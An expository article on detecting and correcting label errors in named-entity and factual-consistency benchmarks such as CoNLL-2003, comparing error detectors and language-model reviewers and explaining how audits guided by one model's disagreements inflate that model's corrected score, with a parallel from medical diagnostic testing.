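Cross-validation takes a lot of compute because it usually means training ten models. Klie and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead train one model on all the data and use it to check the same data. On CoNLL-2003, this lowered the recall of a detector that flags every label that differs from the model's prediction by 0.30.

Training-dynamics measures also need only one model, but they record its predictions after every epoch (one pass through the data). *Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced two of these measures. Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the annotators' label over all epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. The invented figures below are for one correct label and one wrong one.

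| Label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baghdad" as LOC | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| "William" as PER | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

After the fifth epoch the two labels are almost indistinguishable. The average still shows that the model was slow to accept the wrong one.

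The area under the margin, from *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020), is the average of an example's margin over all epochs. The margin is the model's raw score for the annotators' label, before conversion to a probability, minus its highest raw score for any other label. A negative average means that the model mostly favoured a different label.

The method sets its cutoff for suspicious margins by giving some training items a class that doesn't exist, which the model can learn only by rote. It treats any real label with a similar or lower margin as an error. *DynClean* (2025) adapted this to named entities, using separate sets of fake-class items for entities and for text outside them. It used four datasets that software had labelled by matching text against lists of names. Models trained after the suspect labels were removed had F1 scores about 3%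 to 9% higher.

However, planted errors are probably a poor guide to annotators' mistakes. A model learns planted errors late because no pattern in the text predicts them, but it learns many of the annotators' mistakes early, so those labels can have better margins than the planted ones.

Because the models learn so quickly, stopping training early helps little. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested an ideal case, stopping at the epoch that scored best on the clean test labels. F1 rose by only about 0.7 points on average across their six kinds of real noise, and from 89.84 to 89.88 on the original CoNLL-2003 labels.

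### Fifteen measures on six kinds of noise

*Token-Level Metrics for Detecting Incorrect Gold Annotations in Named Entity Recognition* (Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) compares 15 measures that need only one training run. Four, such as the model's highest probability for any class, come from a single epoch. Six are training-dynamics measures. The other five are based on the network's internals, such as how early in its layers the final prediction appears.

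One study used six sets of labels for the same 4,879 CoNLL-2003 sentences and treated CleanCoNLL's labels as correct. It split the tokens into four groups by whether the training label was O or an entity tag and whether the model currently agreed with it. A token labelled O where the model predicts a name may be an unlabelled entity that the model has not yet learned to label O.

The table gives the best score in each family of measures, averaged over the six sets. The score is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight, because throwing out good labels is harmful.

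| Training label | Model | Single epoch | Training dynamics | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Disagrees | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.821 |
| Entity | Disagrees | 0.678 | 0.681 | 0.621 |
| O | Agrees | 0.536 | 0.628 | 0.559 |
| Entity | Agrees | 0.349 | 0.477 | 0.319 |

Training-dynamics measures performed best in every group, but their lead was tiny where the model disagreed with the label. Simply flagging every such disagreement scored 0.89 for O labels and 0.67 for entity labels. The training-dynamics measures worked best early in training, in the first two epochs for O labels and the fourth for entity labels.

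The extra information from many epochs helped more once the model had learned the label, but by then detection was poor. Merdjanovska and Akbik warn that with detection at 0.477, filtering could introduce more errors than it removes.

They then cleaned the labels in two ways and retrained the model. Masking left each flagged token out of training, while relabelling replaced its label with the model's prediction. The table gives F1 on clean test labels, for tokens where the model disagreed with the label.

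| Source of the training labels | Noise | No cleaning | O labels masked | O labels relabelled | Entity labels masked | Entity labels relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotators | 5.5% | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 90.3 |
| Crowd workers, right answer kept if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 87.1 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Matching against lists of names | 31.3% | 69.7 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
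| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 71.2 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Rules and other models, majority vote | 40.4% | 64.9 | 64.6 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 61.8 | 62.3 | 61.9 | 64.6 | 61.5 |

For O labels, relabelling beat masking on every label set except GPT-3.5's. It helped most where annotators or name lists had missed many names, since the model could fill them in. The errors from rules and GPT-3.5 were mostly spurious or wrong-type labels, and masking suspect entity labels worked better on those sets. Masking entity labels hurt the majority-vote set, whose main fault was missing names. The paper's general conclusion that relabelling is better therefore holds for missing names but not for every kind of error.

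Benchmarks mostly have the first kind of noise, and cleaning did not help with it. Relabelling raised the noise from 5.5% to 5.7% when applied to O labels and to 6.3% when applied to entity labels. Only 44% of the flagged entity tokens were mislabelled, so relabelling often replaced a correct label with the model's prediction.

Even a perfect error detector would not have helped much. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the clean labels to find and remove every sentence with an error from the original annotators' training data. The model then reached an F1 of 90.3, compared with 94.0 when trained on corrected labels. One likely reason is that CleanCoNLL changed the type of many sports teams, so removing sentences with the old type leaves the model few examples of the new one.

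Choosing the best measure and cut-off also required clean labels, which an auditor doesn't have. Merdjanovska and Akbik report that their English settings carried over to German and Estonian. They did in Estonian, where the best treatment of each label set gained about 3 to 6 points. But in German, only 14% of the O labels flagged with those settings in the original annotators' data were wrong.

### Eighteen detectors on CoNLL-2003

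Klie and colleagues tested error detectors on CoNLL-2003 by treating the labels in the Reiss version as correct. The test set had 5,505 names in 3,380 sentences, and 262 of the names (4.8%) had the wrong type in the original. Klie and colleagues left boundary errors and unlabelled entities for future work, so their results don't show how well detectors find unlabelled names, the errors that matter most when a language model is scored.

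The next table compares some of their results with those on GUM, a corpus of grammatical tags in which they randomly changed 5% of the labels.

| Detector | Measure | GUM, random errors | CoNLL-2003, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference between model and label | F1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Confident learning | F1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Ensemble of weak models, after Reiss and colleagues | F1 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
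| Variation n-grams | F1 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Self-confidence | Average precision | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Confidence across epochs | Average precision | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Label entropy | Average precision | 0.60 | 0.19 |

Label entropy measures how mixed a name's labels are across the corpus, without using a model. It ignores a name's most common label.

The two corpora have almost the same share of errors, yet self-confidence detects them nearly perfectly in one and poorly in the other. Part of the gap could come from the different tasks, but Chong and colleagues found a similar gap within a single dataset. They replaced correct tags in tweets either at random or with labels from individual crowd workers who had disagreed with the final answer. The random errors had distinctively high losses, while the losses of the human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels.

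The human errors also harmed models more. As Chong and colleagues added more of them, accuracy on clean labels fell steadily, and in the harder versions accuracy on equally noisy test labels seemed to rise. A detector's score on random errors is therefore closer to an upper limit than a prediction of how well it will find human errors.

### Errors and inconsistencies

To see what the detectors were missing, Klie and colleagues read the CoNLL-2003 errors and separated true errors, which have one clear right answer, from inconsistencies, where similar names have different labels. They called an error easy if at least half of the 16 applicable detectors found it, medium if at least four did, and hard otherwise. Each cell gives the percentage of true errors found, followed by the percentage of inconsistencies. For detectors that rank, they counted the top 10% as flagged.

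| Detector | Easy (50 cases) | Medium (78) | Hard (165) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference between model and label | 100 / 94 | 82 / 31 | 0 / 0 |
| Self-confidence | 100 / 100 | 94 / 36 | 0 / 0 |
| Ensemble of weak models | 100 / 94 | 82 / 52 | 65 / 9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40 / 61 | 22 / 44 | 17 / 14 |
| Label entropy | 29 / 55 | 0 / 63 | 0 / 4 |
| Variation n-grams | 3 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

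Detectors that compare a model's prediction with the label were good at finding true errors but much worse at finding inconsistencies, because a model trained on the labels learns the annotators' habits. Label entropy found 63% of the medium inconsistencies but none of the medium true errors. The nearest-neighbour detector, which uses the labels of names with similar representations in a language model, was also better at finding inconsistencies than true errors. Klie and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of detector.

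Variation n-grams failed because names in this corpus rarely appear twice between the same words, even though Klie and colleagues required only one matching word on each side. They also searched only the test set, and a larger text would have contained more repeats.

About three-quarters of the hard cases were inconsistencies, mostly in sports teams, and some of these were probably not mistakes. Klie and colleagues give the example of the football club Fiorentina, which is labelled an organisation in the corpus, while Japan's national team is labelled a location. The MUC rules call for this difference, so when the Reiss version is the key, a detector is penalised for not flagging "Japan" even though the label follows the original guidelines.

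### Errors in the answer key

The ensemble's strong result on hard errors should be discounted similarly. The answer key contains corrections that Reiss and colleagues made after using an ensemble of this design to find errors, so it is more likely to include errors that only such an ensemble could find than errors that only another detector could find.

CoNLL++ avoids this bias because people read every sentence, which makes it a better answer key for comparing detectors. Wang and Mueller checked it and reported no false corrections or missed errors, and they estimated that about 8% of the corrections in the Reiss version were wrong. But one of their own examples seems to be a false correction. In a currency dealer's remark ending with "said Sumitomo's Note", CoNLL++ removes the PER label from "Note". The sentence reads most naturally as a quotation from somebody called Note who works at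 Sumitomo. If so, the original label was right, and a detector that accepted it was wrongly penalized.

The choice of answer key probably explains much of the difference between the two tests of self-confidence, which scored up to 0.44 in Wang and Mueller's test and 0.17 in Klie and colleagues'. The first test also ranked sentences, while the second ranked names. The answer key also affects which sentences count as false alarms, since some "clean" sentences near the top of Wang and Mueller's list would count as errors under Rücker and Akbik's labels. The six-noise comparisons used CleanCoNLL as the answer key, so original labels that break its new rules for teams count as errors, though no detector could infer those rules from the old labels.

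Checking flagged labels by hand can also produce an unreliable answer key. In an earlier study, crowd workers checked product reviews whose sentiment labels confident learning had flagged, and found 302 labels that were wrong and had a clear correction. Chong and colleagues repeated the check with added safeguards against careless workers. This time, the workers confirmed 142 of the 302 errors, couldn't agree on 43, and judged that the original label had been right in the other 117.

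## Language models as reviewers of labels

Error detectors trained on a corpus also learn its annotators' habits, so they tend to accept the inconsistencies they should flag. A language model doesn't need that training, because an auditor can describe the task in a prompt, and using one costs far less than paying a person. But auditors can use the model's answers only if they know how often those answers are right, which depends heavily on the model and the question.

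### Relabelling without seeing the labels

The fullest test of using language models to review labels is *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), which covers factual consistency (whether a short text agrees with its source) and summary quality, not named entities. Each item in these tasks has one label, so a reviewer never has to look for an unlabelled entity or a boundary error.

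The researchers drew 160 examples from each of four factual-consistency datasets. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 labelled every example under four differently worded prompts, without seeing the original label. Each of the eight combinations of model and prompt gave a probability to "consistent" and to "inconsistent". They averaged these probabilities, took the more probable label as the prediction and used its average probability as the confidence.

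Two of the researchers then acted as experts and judged the disputed examples independently. They saw the examples in random order, without the original label or the models' prediction, and afterwards discussed the cases they disagreed on.

| Dataset | Models and label disagree | Label wrong | Disagreements where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
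| Fact-checking (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column follows from the other two. Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, and these rates are minimums because the experts did not check labels that the models accepted. But when a model disagreed with a label, the model was wrong slightly more often than the label. The percentages imply about 182 disagreements and 84 label errors, so accepting every proposed change would have corrected 84 labels and made 98 correct ones wrong.

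When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the experts found the original label wrong in over two-thirds of cases. At lower confidence, the experts mostly sided with the original label. Each confidence band held only about 40 examples, so the true share of wrong labels in the top band could be anywhere from just over half to about 80%.

The summary test gave a similar result. Nahum and colleagues treated crowd workers' 1-to-5 ratings as the original labels and experts' ratings as the correct ones. They counted a disagreement only if the models' rating was more than one point from the crowd workers', since a stricter rule would have flagged over half the dataset. At every level of confidence, the models' ratings were closer to the experts' than the crowd workers' were, and the gap grew as confidence rose.

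A model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, so using several prompts matters. Across the four prompts, GPT-4's answers agreed with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.71, compared with only 0.22 for Llama 3, a much smaller model. Using more models and prompts made error detection more reliable.

The human reviewers also disagreed on some examples. The two experts agreed on 75.7% of the 222 examples they read before discussing them, and on 93.2% afterwards. Most changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", where one expert had noticed a contradiction that the other had missed. Agreement among crowd workers was barely above chance (kappa 0.07), even after the researchers rejected about half of their submissions.

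### How the corrections changed the ranking

Nahum and colleagues scored nine models on both the original and the corrected labels, and the table shows five of them. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which here measures how well a model ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones.

| Model | Training on these datasets | Original labels | Corrected labels | Rank among nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
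| GPT-4 | None | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd → 1st |
| PaLM 2 | None | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th → 3rd |
| Llama 3 | None | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7th → 6th |
| DeBERTa, first trained on a related task | Fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st → 2nd |
| DeBERTa | Fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd → 8th |

The re-annotations of CoNLL-2003 hardly changed the ranking of taggers, nearly all of which had learned from the same labels. The ranking did change here, where the models had learned the task in different ways. All seven language models, which worked from instructions alone, gained 0.09 to 0.12, while both fine-tuned models scored lower than before.

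The fine-tuned models had apparently learned the annotators' bias towards "inconsistent". Where the experts overturned a label, 58% of the correct answers were "consistent", but DeBERTa predicted "consistent" for only 36% of them, almost the same rate as on the undisputed examples, where it matched the labels.

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had selected which labels the experts would check, which favours them. This can't fully explain their gains, because Llama 3 had no part in the selection and gained about as much, though language models may share some tendencies.

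### Judging labels that the model can see

Auditors can also show a model the existing labels and ask whether they are right. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026) tested this on names in Luxembourgish, a language with about 400,000 speakers. They took names from links in the Luxembourgish Wikipedia and looked up their types in Wikidata, much as Rücker and Akbik did for CleanCoNLL. Wikipedia usually links a name only once per article, so many names had no label. They filled some of the gaps with a small Luxembourgish model and rules for dates.

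This left 74,710 sentences of uneven quality. The researchers asked a language model to keep a sentence only if every label was correct and none was missing. To choose the model, they had two native speakers judge 500 sentences under the same instructions. The speakers agreed on 414 (a kappa of 0.66), settled the rest by discussion, and kept 182 of the 500. The table compares seven models' verdicts with the speakers' final verdicts.

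| Judge | Verdicts that match (of 500) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 405 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 367 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 362 | 0.45 |
| Command A | 349 | 0.40 |
| Discarding every sentence | 318 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 (8B) | 236 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 177 | −0.29 |

People kept 182 of the 500 sentences, so the row for discarding every sentence represents agreement on the other 318. Two models agreed with people less often than that, and three others did better by at most 49 sentences. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gave identical verdicts on all 500, which is surprising for two models of different sizes.

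Plum and colleagues describe GPT-5 as approaching human agreement, but the figures they compare measure different things. GPT-5 matched the final verdict that the two annotators reached together on 405 of the 500 sentences, while 414 is the number of sentences on which the annotators agreed with each other. On each of the 86 sentences where they disagreed, the final verdict matched one of them, so the average annotator matched it on 457 sentences. GPT-5 departed from the final verdict 95 times and the average annotator 43 times. This comparison somewhat favors the annotators, because they helped to decide the final verdict.

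The results also differ widely between kinds of sentence, which the averages don't show. Plum and colleagues broke down the results for 388 sentences on which both annotators had agreed (fewer than the 414 they report elsewhere). GPT-5 judged the 60 sentences that contained no names almost perfectly, with an F1 of 99.2, but Gemma 3 rejected all 60, apparently because it treated the absence of names as a mistake.

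GPT-OSS-120B had no such trouble, with an F1 of 97.4 on these sentences, but it rejected 52 of the 71 human-approved sentences with person names. All the judges did poorly on MISC, and GPT-5 kept none of the human-approved sentences with a MISC label. Only 317 of the roughly 44,700 mentions in the finished dataset are MISC, partly for this reason and partly because the Wikipedia links supplied no MISC labels.

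GPT-5 did much worse when the researchers asked it to label sentences itself, giving every token the tag O. It labels names competently in other studies, so the prompt or the output format probably caused the failure.

A model that can see a label may also be biased towards it. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reports this anchoring in three models on a related task, deciding whether two records describe the same thing. When the prompt revealed the label, the models' scores correlated weakly with people's for matching pairs (0.23 to 0.41) but strongly for non-matching pairs (0.78 to 0.87). This is a reason to have the model label the text first and compare its labels with the existing ones afterwards, as Nahum and colleagues did.

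A model may have memorised the labels of a well-known benchmark, even if they are hidden from it during review. Nahum and colleagues point out that such a model would be more likely to reproduce the dataset's errors than to find them. This risk applies to CoNLL-2003, because ChatGPT could output the opening of its training set with the labels.

### When models write both the labels and the verdicts

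In *FINERWEB*, Golde, Haller and Akbik (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 label about 225,000 passages in 91 languages, then merged the two sets of labels. A third model, Qwen3-235B, reviewed 25 passages per language and reported that 3,961 of 66,329 annotations (5.97%) were wrong. It also reported 4,062 missing annotations, equal to 6.12% of the number of existing ones.

Golde and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the dataset's main weakness. But the two counts are nearly equal, and Qwen3 rated completeness slightly higher (4.05 out of 5) than correctness (3.99).

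More basically, the percentages show only how often one model rejected the work of two others. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 produced identical annotations just 31.5% of the time, and the merged set includes many names that only one of them had marked, yet Qwen3 labeled only about 6% of the result as wrong. One reason may be that the dataset has no fixed list of types. It contains 235,000 different type names, so a judge can accept almost any sensible answer. Model judges can also be too lenient, as ToMMeR found in a comparison with human raters.

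These rates are therefore not comparable with the 7.0% of labels that CleanCoNLL changed in CoNLL-2003, where people checked the corrections against written rules. The rates would be more informative if people had judged a sample of the same passages.

### Which mistakes a model reviewer is likely to make

A model that reviews a corpus by relabelling it flags every place where its labels differ from the annotators', so its own mistakes can produce false flags. If it misses a name, it flags a correct label as spurious, and if it marks an ordinary word as a name, it reports a missing label where none belongs.

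*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* reports how many such mistakes two open-weight models from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, made on four English benchmarks. The prompts ranged from a basic instruction to instructions refined over several rounds by published methods (EvoPrompt and DiZiNER). The table covers seven of the twelve sets of labels, and its last four columns are shares of all the mistakes in each set.

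| Benchmark | Model and prompt | F1 of the labels | Missed a name | Marked a non-entity | Wrong type | Wrong boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (subset) | GPT-OSS, schema | 85.0 | 27.2% | 16.1% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| CoNLL-2003 (subset) | GPT-OSS, EvoPrompt | 80.5 | 20.7% | 18.9% | 50.2% | 10.2% |
| CoNLL-2003 (subset) | GPT-OSS, basic | 75.1 | 17.0% | 43.1% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| OntoNotes | GPT-OSS, EvoPrompt | 70.8 | 31.1% | 29.4% | 9.3% | 30.2% |
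| OntoNotes | Qwen3, DiZiNER | 60.7 | 58.3% | 16.3% | 5.0% | 20.4% |
| BC5CDR | GPT-OSS, schema | 74.1 | 63.0% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.2% |
| Wikigold | GPT-OSS, EvoPrompt | 75.9 | 13.5% | 64.3% | 11.8% | 10.4% |

On BC5CDR, which marks only chemicals and diseases, the model mostly missed names, so as a reviewer it would mostly flag correct labels as spurious. On Wikigold, with the EvoPrompt instructions, it would mostly flag labels as missing that the guidelines do not require. Type confusions dominate in one CoNLL-2003 set, but on BC5CDR the model rarely mistakes a chemical for a disease.

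The profile also changes with the prompt. The three CoNLL-2003 rows come from the same model and sentences, but the largest group of mistakes is non-entities with the basic prompt and wrong types with EvoPrompt. An auditor therefore has to measure the profile on a small set of labels that people have checked.

The first row suggests roughly how often the model's objections would be right. On these CoNLL-2003 sentences, the original annotators' labels have an F1 of 94.5 against the clean version, and the best model's labels have an F1 of 85.0. If their mistakes rarely coincide, annotator errors account for about 5.5 points of disagreement and model errors for 15, so only about a quarter of the model's objections would be real label errors. That is close to CrossWeigh's hit rate on the same corpus. Stronger models now exist and should do better.

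Replacing the annotators' labels with the model's would make the corpus worse. XLM-RoBERTa scored 84.4 after training on labels written by a language model, compared with about 90 after training on the original annotators' labels.

Models that mark too many entities can fill an audit with false reports. In the English test set of Universal NER, GPT-5 Mini marked nearly twice as many entities as people did, so as a reviewer it would have proposed at least 580 additions. When Blevins and colleagues revised their English labels for the new release, they changed a handful and added none. They did not audit every label, so some real omissions may remain, but hundreds are unlikely. They see promise in using models to find annotators' errors and flaws in guidelines, and plan to explore it.

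### Asking for one kind of error at a time

The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) had language models revise their own labels on CrossNER, an English benchmark covering politics, science, music, literature and artificial intelligence. They first asked the models to "check and fix any errors". The models often deleted valid names or changed correct types, apparently because the prompt implied that there were mistakes to find, and recall dropped noticeably.

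They then wrote three prompts, one each for spurious labels, missing labels and wrong types. Each contained examples of only that kind of error, with corrections, and instructions to change a label only if the model was confident and otherwise to reply that all the annotations were correct. For comparison, they also wrote a single prompt covering all three kinds, with examples and the same instructions.

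| Procedure | Average F1 over the five subjects |
|---|---|
| Model labels the text, with 100 labelled examples | 79.44 |
| Then revises its labels with one combined prompt | 80.50 |
| Then revises its labels with three separate prompts | 81.85 |

The gains are modest, and the model was correcting its own work rather than people's. Still, the same prompts could be used in an audit, and the comparison suggests that narrow questions work better than a general request to find errors.

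Zhang and colleagues also noticed that models of different sizes often wrongly tagged capitalised phrases such as "Table 1" or "The University" as names. News headlines in capitals, which are common in CoNLL-2003, could well cause the same problem.

### Ranking suspects and deciding cases

The evidence supports using a strong model to decide which labels people should read first. Nahum and colleagues showed that a model's confidence can be used to rank the most likely errors first, but their method needs one probability per item, and a sentence can contain any number of names. Zhang and colleagues scored sentences by the average log-probability of the tokens in each marked name and its tags. This ignores the rest of the sentence, so a name the model missed doesn't affect the score.

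Repeated sampling might give a more suitable score for names. Nahum and colleagues suggest sampling several answers to estimate probabilities when a provider does not reveal them. An auditor could count how many of ten answers include each name, then first check the names that appear in nearly all the answers but not in the gold file.

Auditors should not change a test set's labels on a model's verdict alone. In the factual-consistency data, up to a third of the objections made with more than 95% confidence were mistaken. Auditors also have to test each kind of verdict separately, since human checkers of OpenAI's Privacy Filter audit agreed with 100% of the model's verdicts on missing labels but only 85% of those on spurious ones.

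Automatic correction can be good enough for training data, where a few wrong changes do little harm if most are right. Nahum and colleagues reversed labels when their models confidently predicted the opposite, and fine-tuned models then scored up to 4% higher. In a test set, however, every wrong change penalises a model that gives the correct answer.

The main argument for combining language-model and human review is that it saves time and money. GPT-5-mini judged all 74,710 Luxembourgish sentences for about $25. Each native speaker took six hours to review 500 sentences, and at that rate would need about 900 hours for the whole collection but 24 hours for the 2,000 most suspicious sentences.

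## How an audit can bias the corrected score

A disagreement-only audit reviews just the places where a model's output differs from the gold labels, which saves most of the reading. But if the model and the annotators made the same mistake, nobody reviews it. The faulty label stays in the gold file, so that model gets credit for its mistake and any model that gets the name right is marked wrong.

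### Three audits of the same gold file

In the earlier example with 1,000 true mentions, the gold file has 40 omissions, 30 wrong types and 10 spurious labels. Model B repeats the 30 wrong types and makes 20 type errors of its own. It therefore differs from the gold file in 70 places: the 40 omissions, the 10 spurious labels and its own 20 errors.

Suppose reviewers judge all 70 correctly. They add the 40 missing labels, delete the 10 spurious ones and reject B's answer in the other 20 cases. The gold file now holds 1,000 labels, 970 of them correct. B matches 980 and scores 98.0%, while the perfect model A matches 970 and scores 97.0%. Against the true labels, B would score 95.0% and A 100%. The audit's 50 correct changes leave B's one-point lead unchanged.

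The corrected F1 depends on which model is used to select the cases for review. Model D makes no type errors but misses the same 40 names that the annotators missed. The table gives F1 after audits guided by different models, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Model that guides the audit | Label errors left | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 80 | 94.4% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| B | 30 wrong types | 97.0% | 98.0% | 94.9% |
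| D | 40 unlabelled entities | 98.0% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| A | None | 100.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% |

Each audit gives the highest score to the model that guides it. When D is the guide, nobody looks for the 40 names missing from the labels, and D gets a perfect score because it misses them too. Only the audit guided by A gives the true scores, because A is a perfect model, and anyone who had one would not need the benchmark.

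An imperfect model can still guide an audit well. Model C, like B, gets 50 types wrong, but its errors are random, so it almost never repeats an annotator's mistake. An audit guided by C would expose practically all 80 annotation errors.

### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued over the same problem in the 1990s, when laboratories began to use DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. Evaluators compared the new tests with bacterial culture, which misses some infections, so a correct positive could be counted as a false positive. Many evaluators ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed and revised the results, a method they called discrepant analysis. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this method makes a new test look better than it is, even if the third test is perfect.

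The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates the objection with an invented example in which a new test and an older, imperfect one each classify 220 people.

| New test | Older test | People | Truly have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
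| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 people with the condition, so its true sensitivity (the medical name for recall) is 86.3%. Measured against the older test, it seems to find 40 of 44, or 90.9%. If a perfect third test then settles the nine disagreements, the new test seems to find 45 of 46, or 97.8%. The revision moves the estimate further from the truth, mainly because nobody retested the six people whom both tests missed. Those six correspond to the 40 names that D and the annotators both missed.

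The FDA calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution". It notes that revision can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so even replacing the third test with a coin toss would improve the apparent result. The same is true of revising name labels. If reviewers tossed a coin for each of B's 70 disagreements, B's F1 would rise from 95.4% to about 97.7%, close to the 98.0% it would get from flawless reviewers. A higher score for the guide is therefore very weak evidence that the corrections were right.

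Defenders of discrepant analysis claimed that its estimates of specificity (the share of people without the condition who test negative) were usually less biased than estimates from culture alone. The FDA's example supports this claim. The new test's true specificity is 99.4%, and its apparent specificity is 97.2% against the older test and 100% after revision. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, responded with a published case in which he found the overestimates large enough to matter clinically. He also objected on principle to letting a new test help determine the truth it is measured against.

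Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, took a position between the two. They found that the revised figures are always higher than the raw ones, but that either can be closer to the truth. I think they are right, and the worked example has both cases. The audit guided by B raises A's score from 94.4% to 97.0%, closer to its true 100%, and B's from 95.4% to 98.0%, further from its true 95%. An evaluator who sees only the scores can't tell which one moved closer to its true value.

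The critics' view has largely prevailed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on testing without a perfect reference, describes the procedure as typically not recommended. Some evaluators still use it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive samples improved to 95.3% after further tests on 62 discrepant results, though 34 of the discrepancies remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* takes a better approach, reporting what an investigation of its discrepancies found but leaving the original performance figures unchanged.

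The choice of third test can add its own bias. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* discusses four studies of a panel that detects gut infections by PCR, a way of copying DNA. All four used other PCR tests to settle disagreements. The researchers expected these tests to agree with the panel, and they generally did when only the panel was positive. OpenAI took a similar risk when it had GPT-5.4 review Privacy Filter.

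### A hallucination benchmark audited by its disagreements

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks this way. The task is to decide whether a summary of a news article contains a hallucination, meaning something the article does not support. QAGS-C has 235 summaries and SummEval has 1,600.

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary. If both models agreed with the benchmark's label, the researchers treated the label as correct. Where either model disagreed, two human reviewers checked all 41 summaries in QAGS-C but only the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. The researchers assumed that the reviewers' verdicts on the other 142 would have split in the same proportions.

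| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| QAGS-C | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| SummEval | GPT-5 Mini | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| SummEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

The audited scores for QAGS-C depend on all 194 undisputed labels being right. Wherever one is wrong, both models made an error that the audit counts as a success. If ten were wrong, about one in 20, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy would fall back to its pre-audit score of 86.0%, and Gemini's would fall to 91.9%.

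Ten is a reasonable guess. The reviewers overturned 22 of the 41 disputed labels and found a hallucination in 34 of the 41 summaries. Reviewers that strict might well have found hallucinations in some of the summaries that the original annotators and both models had passed as clean.

The reviewers also saw the original label, each model's written reason, and the passage each model objected to, whereas the original annotators had left no reasons. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. Some of these must be real label errors, since Nahum and colleagues' experts found many in similar data without seeing the label or the prediction. But a confident explanation can persuade a reader even when it is wrong, and Atasoy and colleagues suggest that the explanations influenced the decisions. Having the reviewers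 judge some cases without the explanations would have shown how much the explanations mattered.

If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a vote decided between five labels: the original, one from each model and one from each reviewer. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so whenever both models contradicted the original label, their answer won by two votes to one, even though these were the models being tested.

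### Other ways to tilt a correction

An auditor who corrects only one kind of error can change the ranking even if every correction is right. In its Privacy Filter audit, for example, OpenAI acted on the missing labels but not on the spurious ones. In the worked example, D leads B by 96.4% to 95.4% on the original labels. If the auditor only adds the 40 missing labels, B leads D by 97.5% to 94.4%. If the auditor only deletes the 10 spurious labels, D keeps its lead, by 96.9% to 95.9%.

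Many auditors also judge their own work, as Rücker and Akbik did with CleanCoNLL. The two reviewers in the hallucination study were its first and last authors, which may have made them more likely to see an error in a doubtful case.

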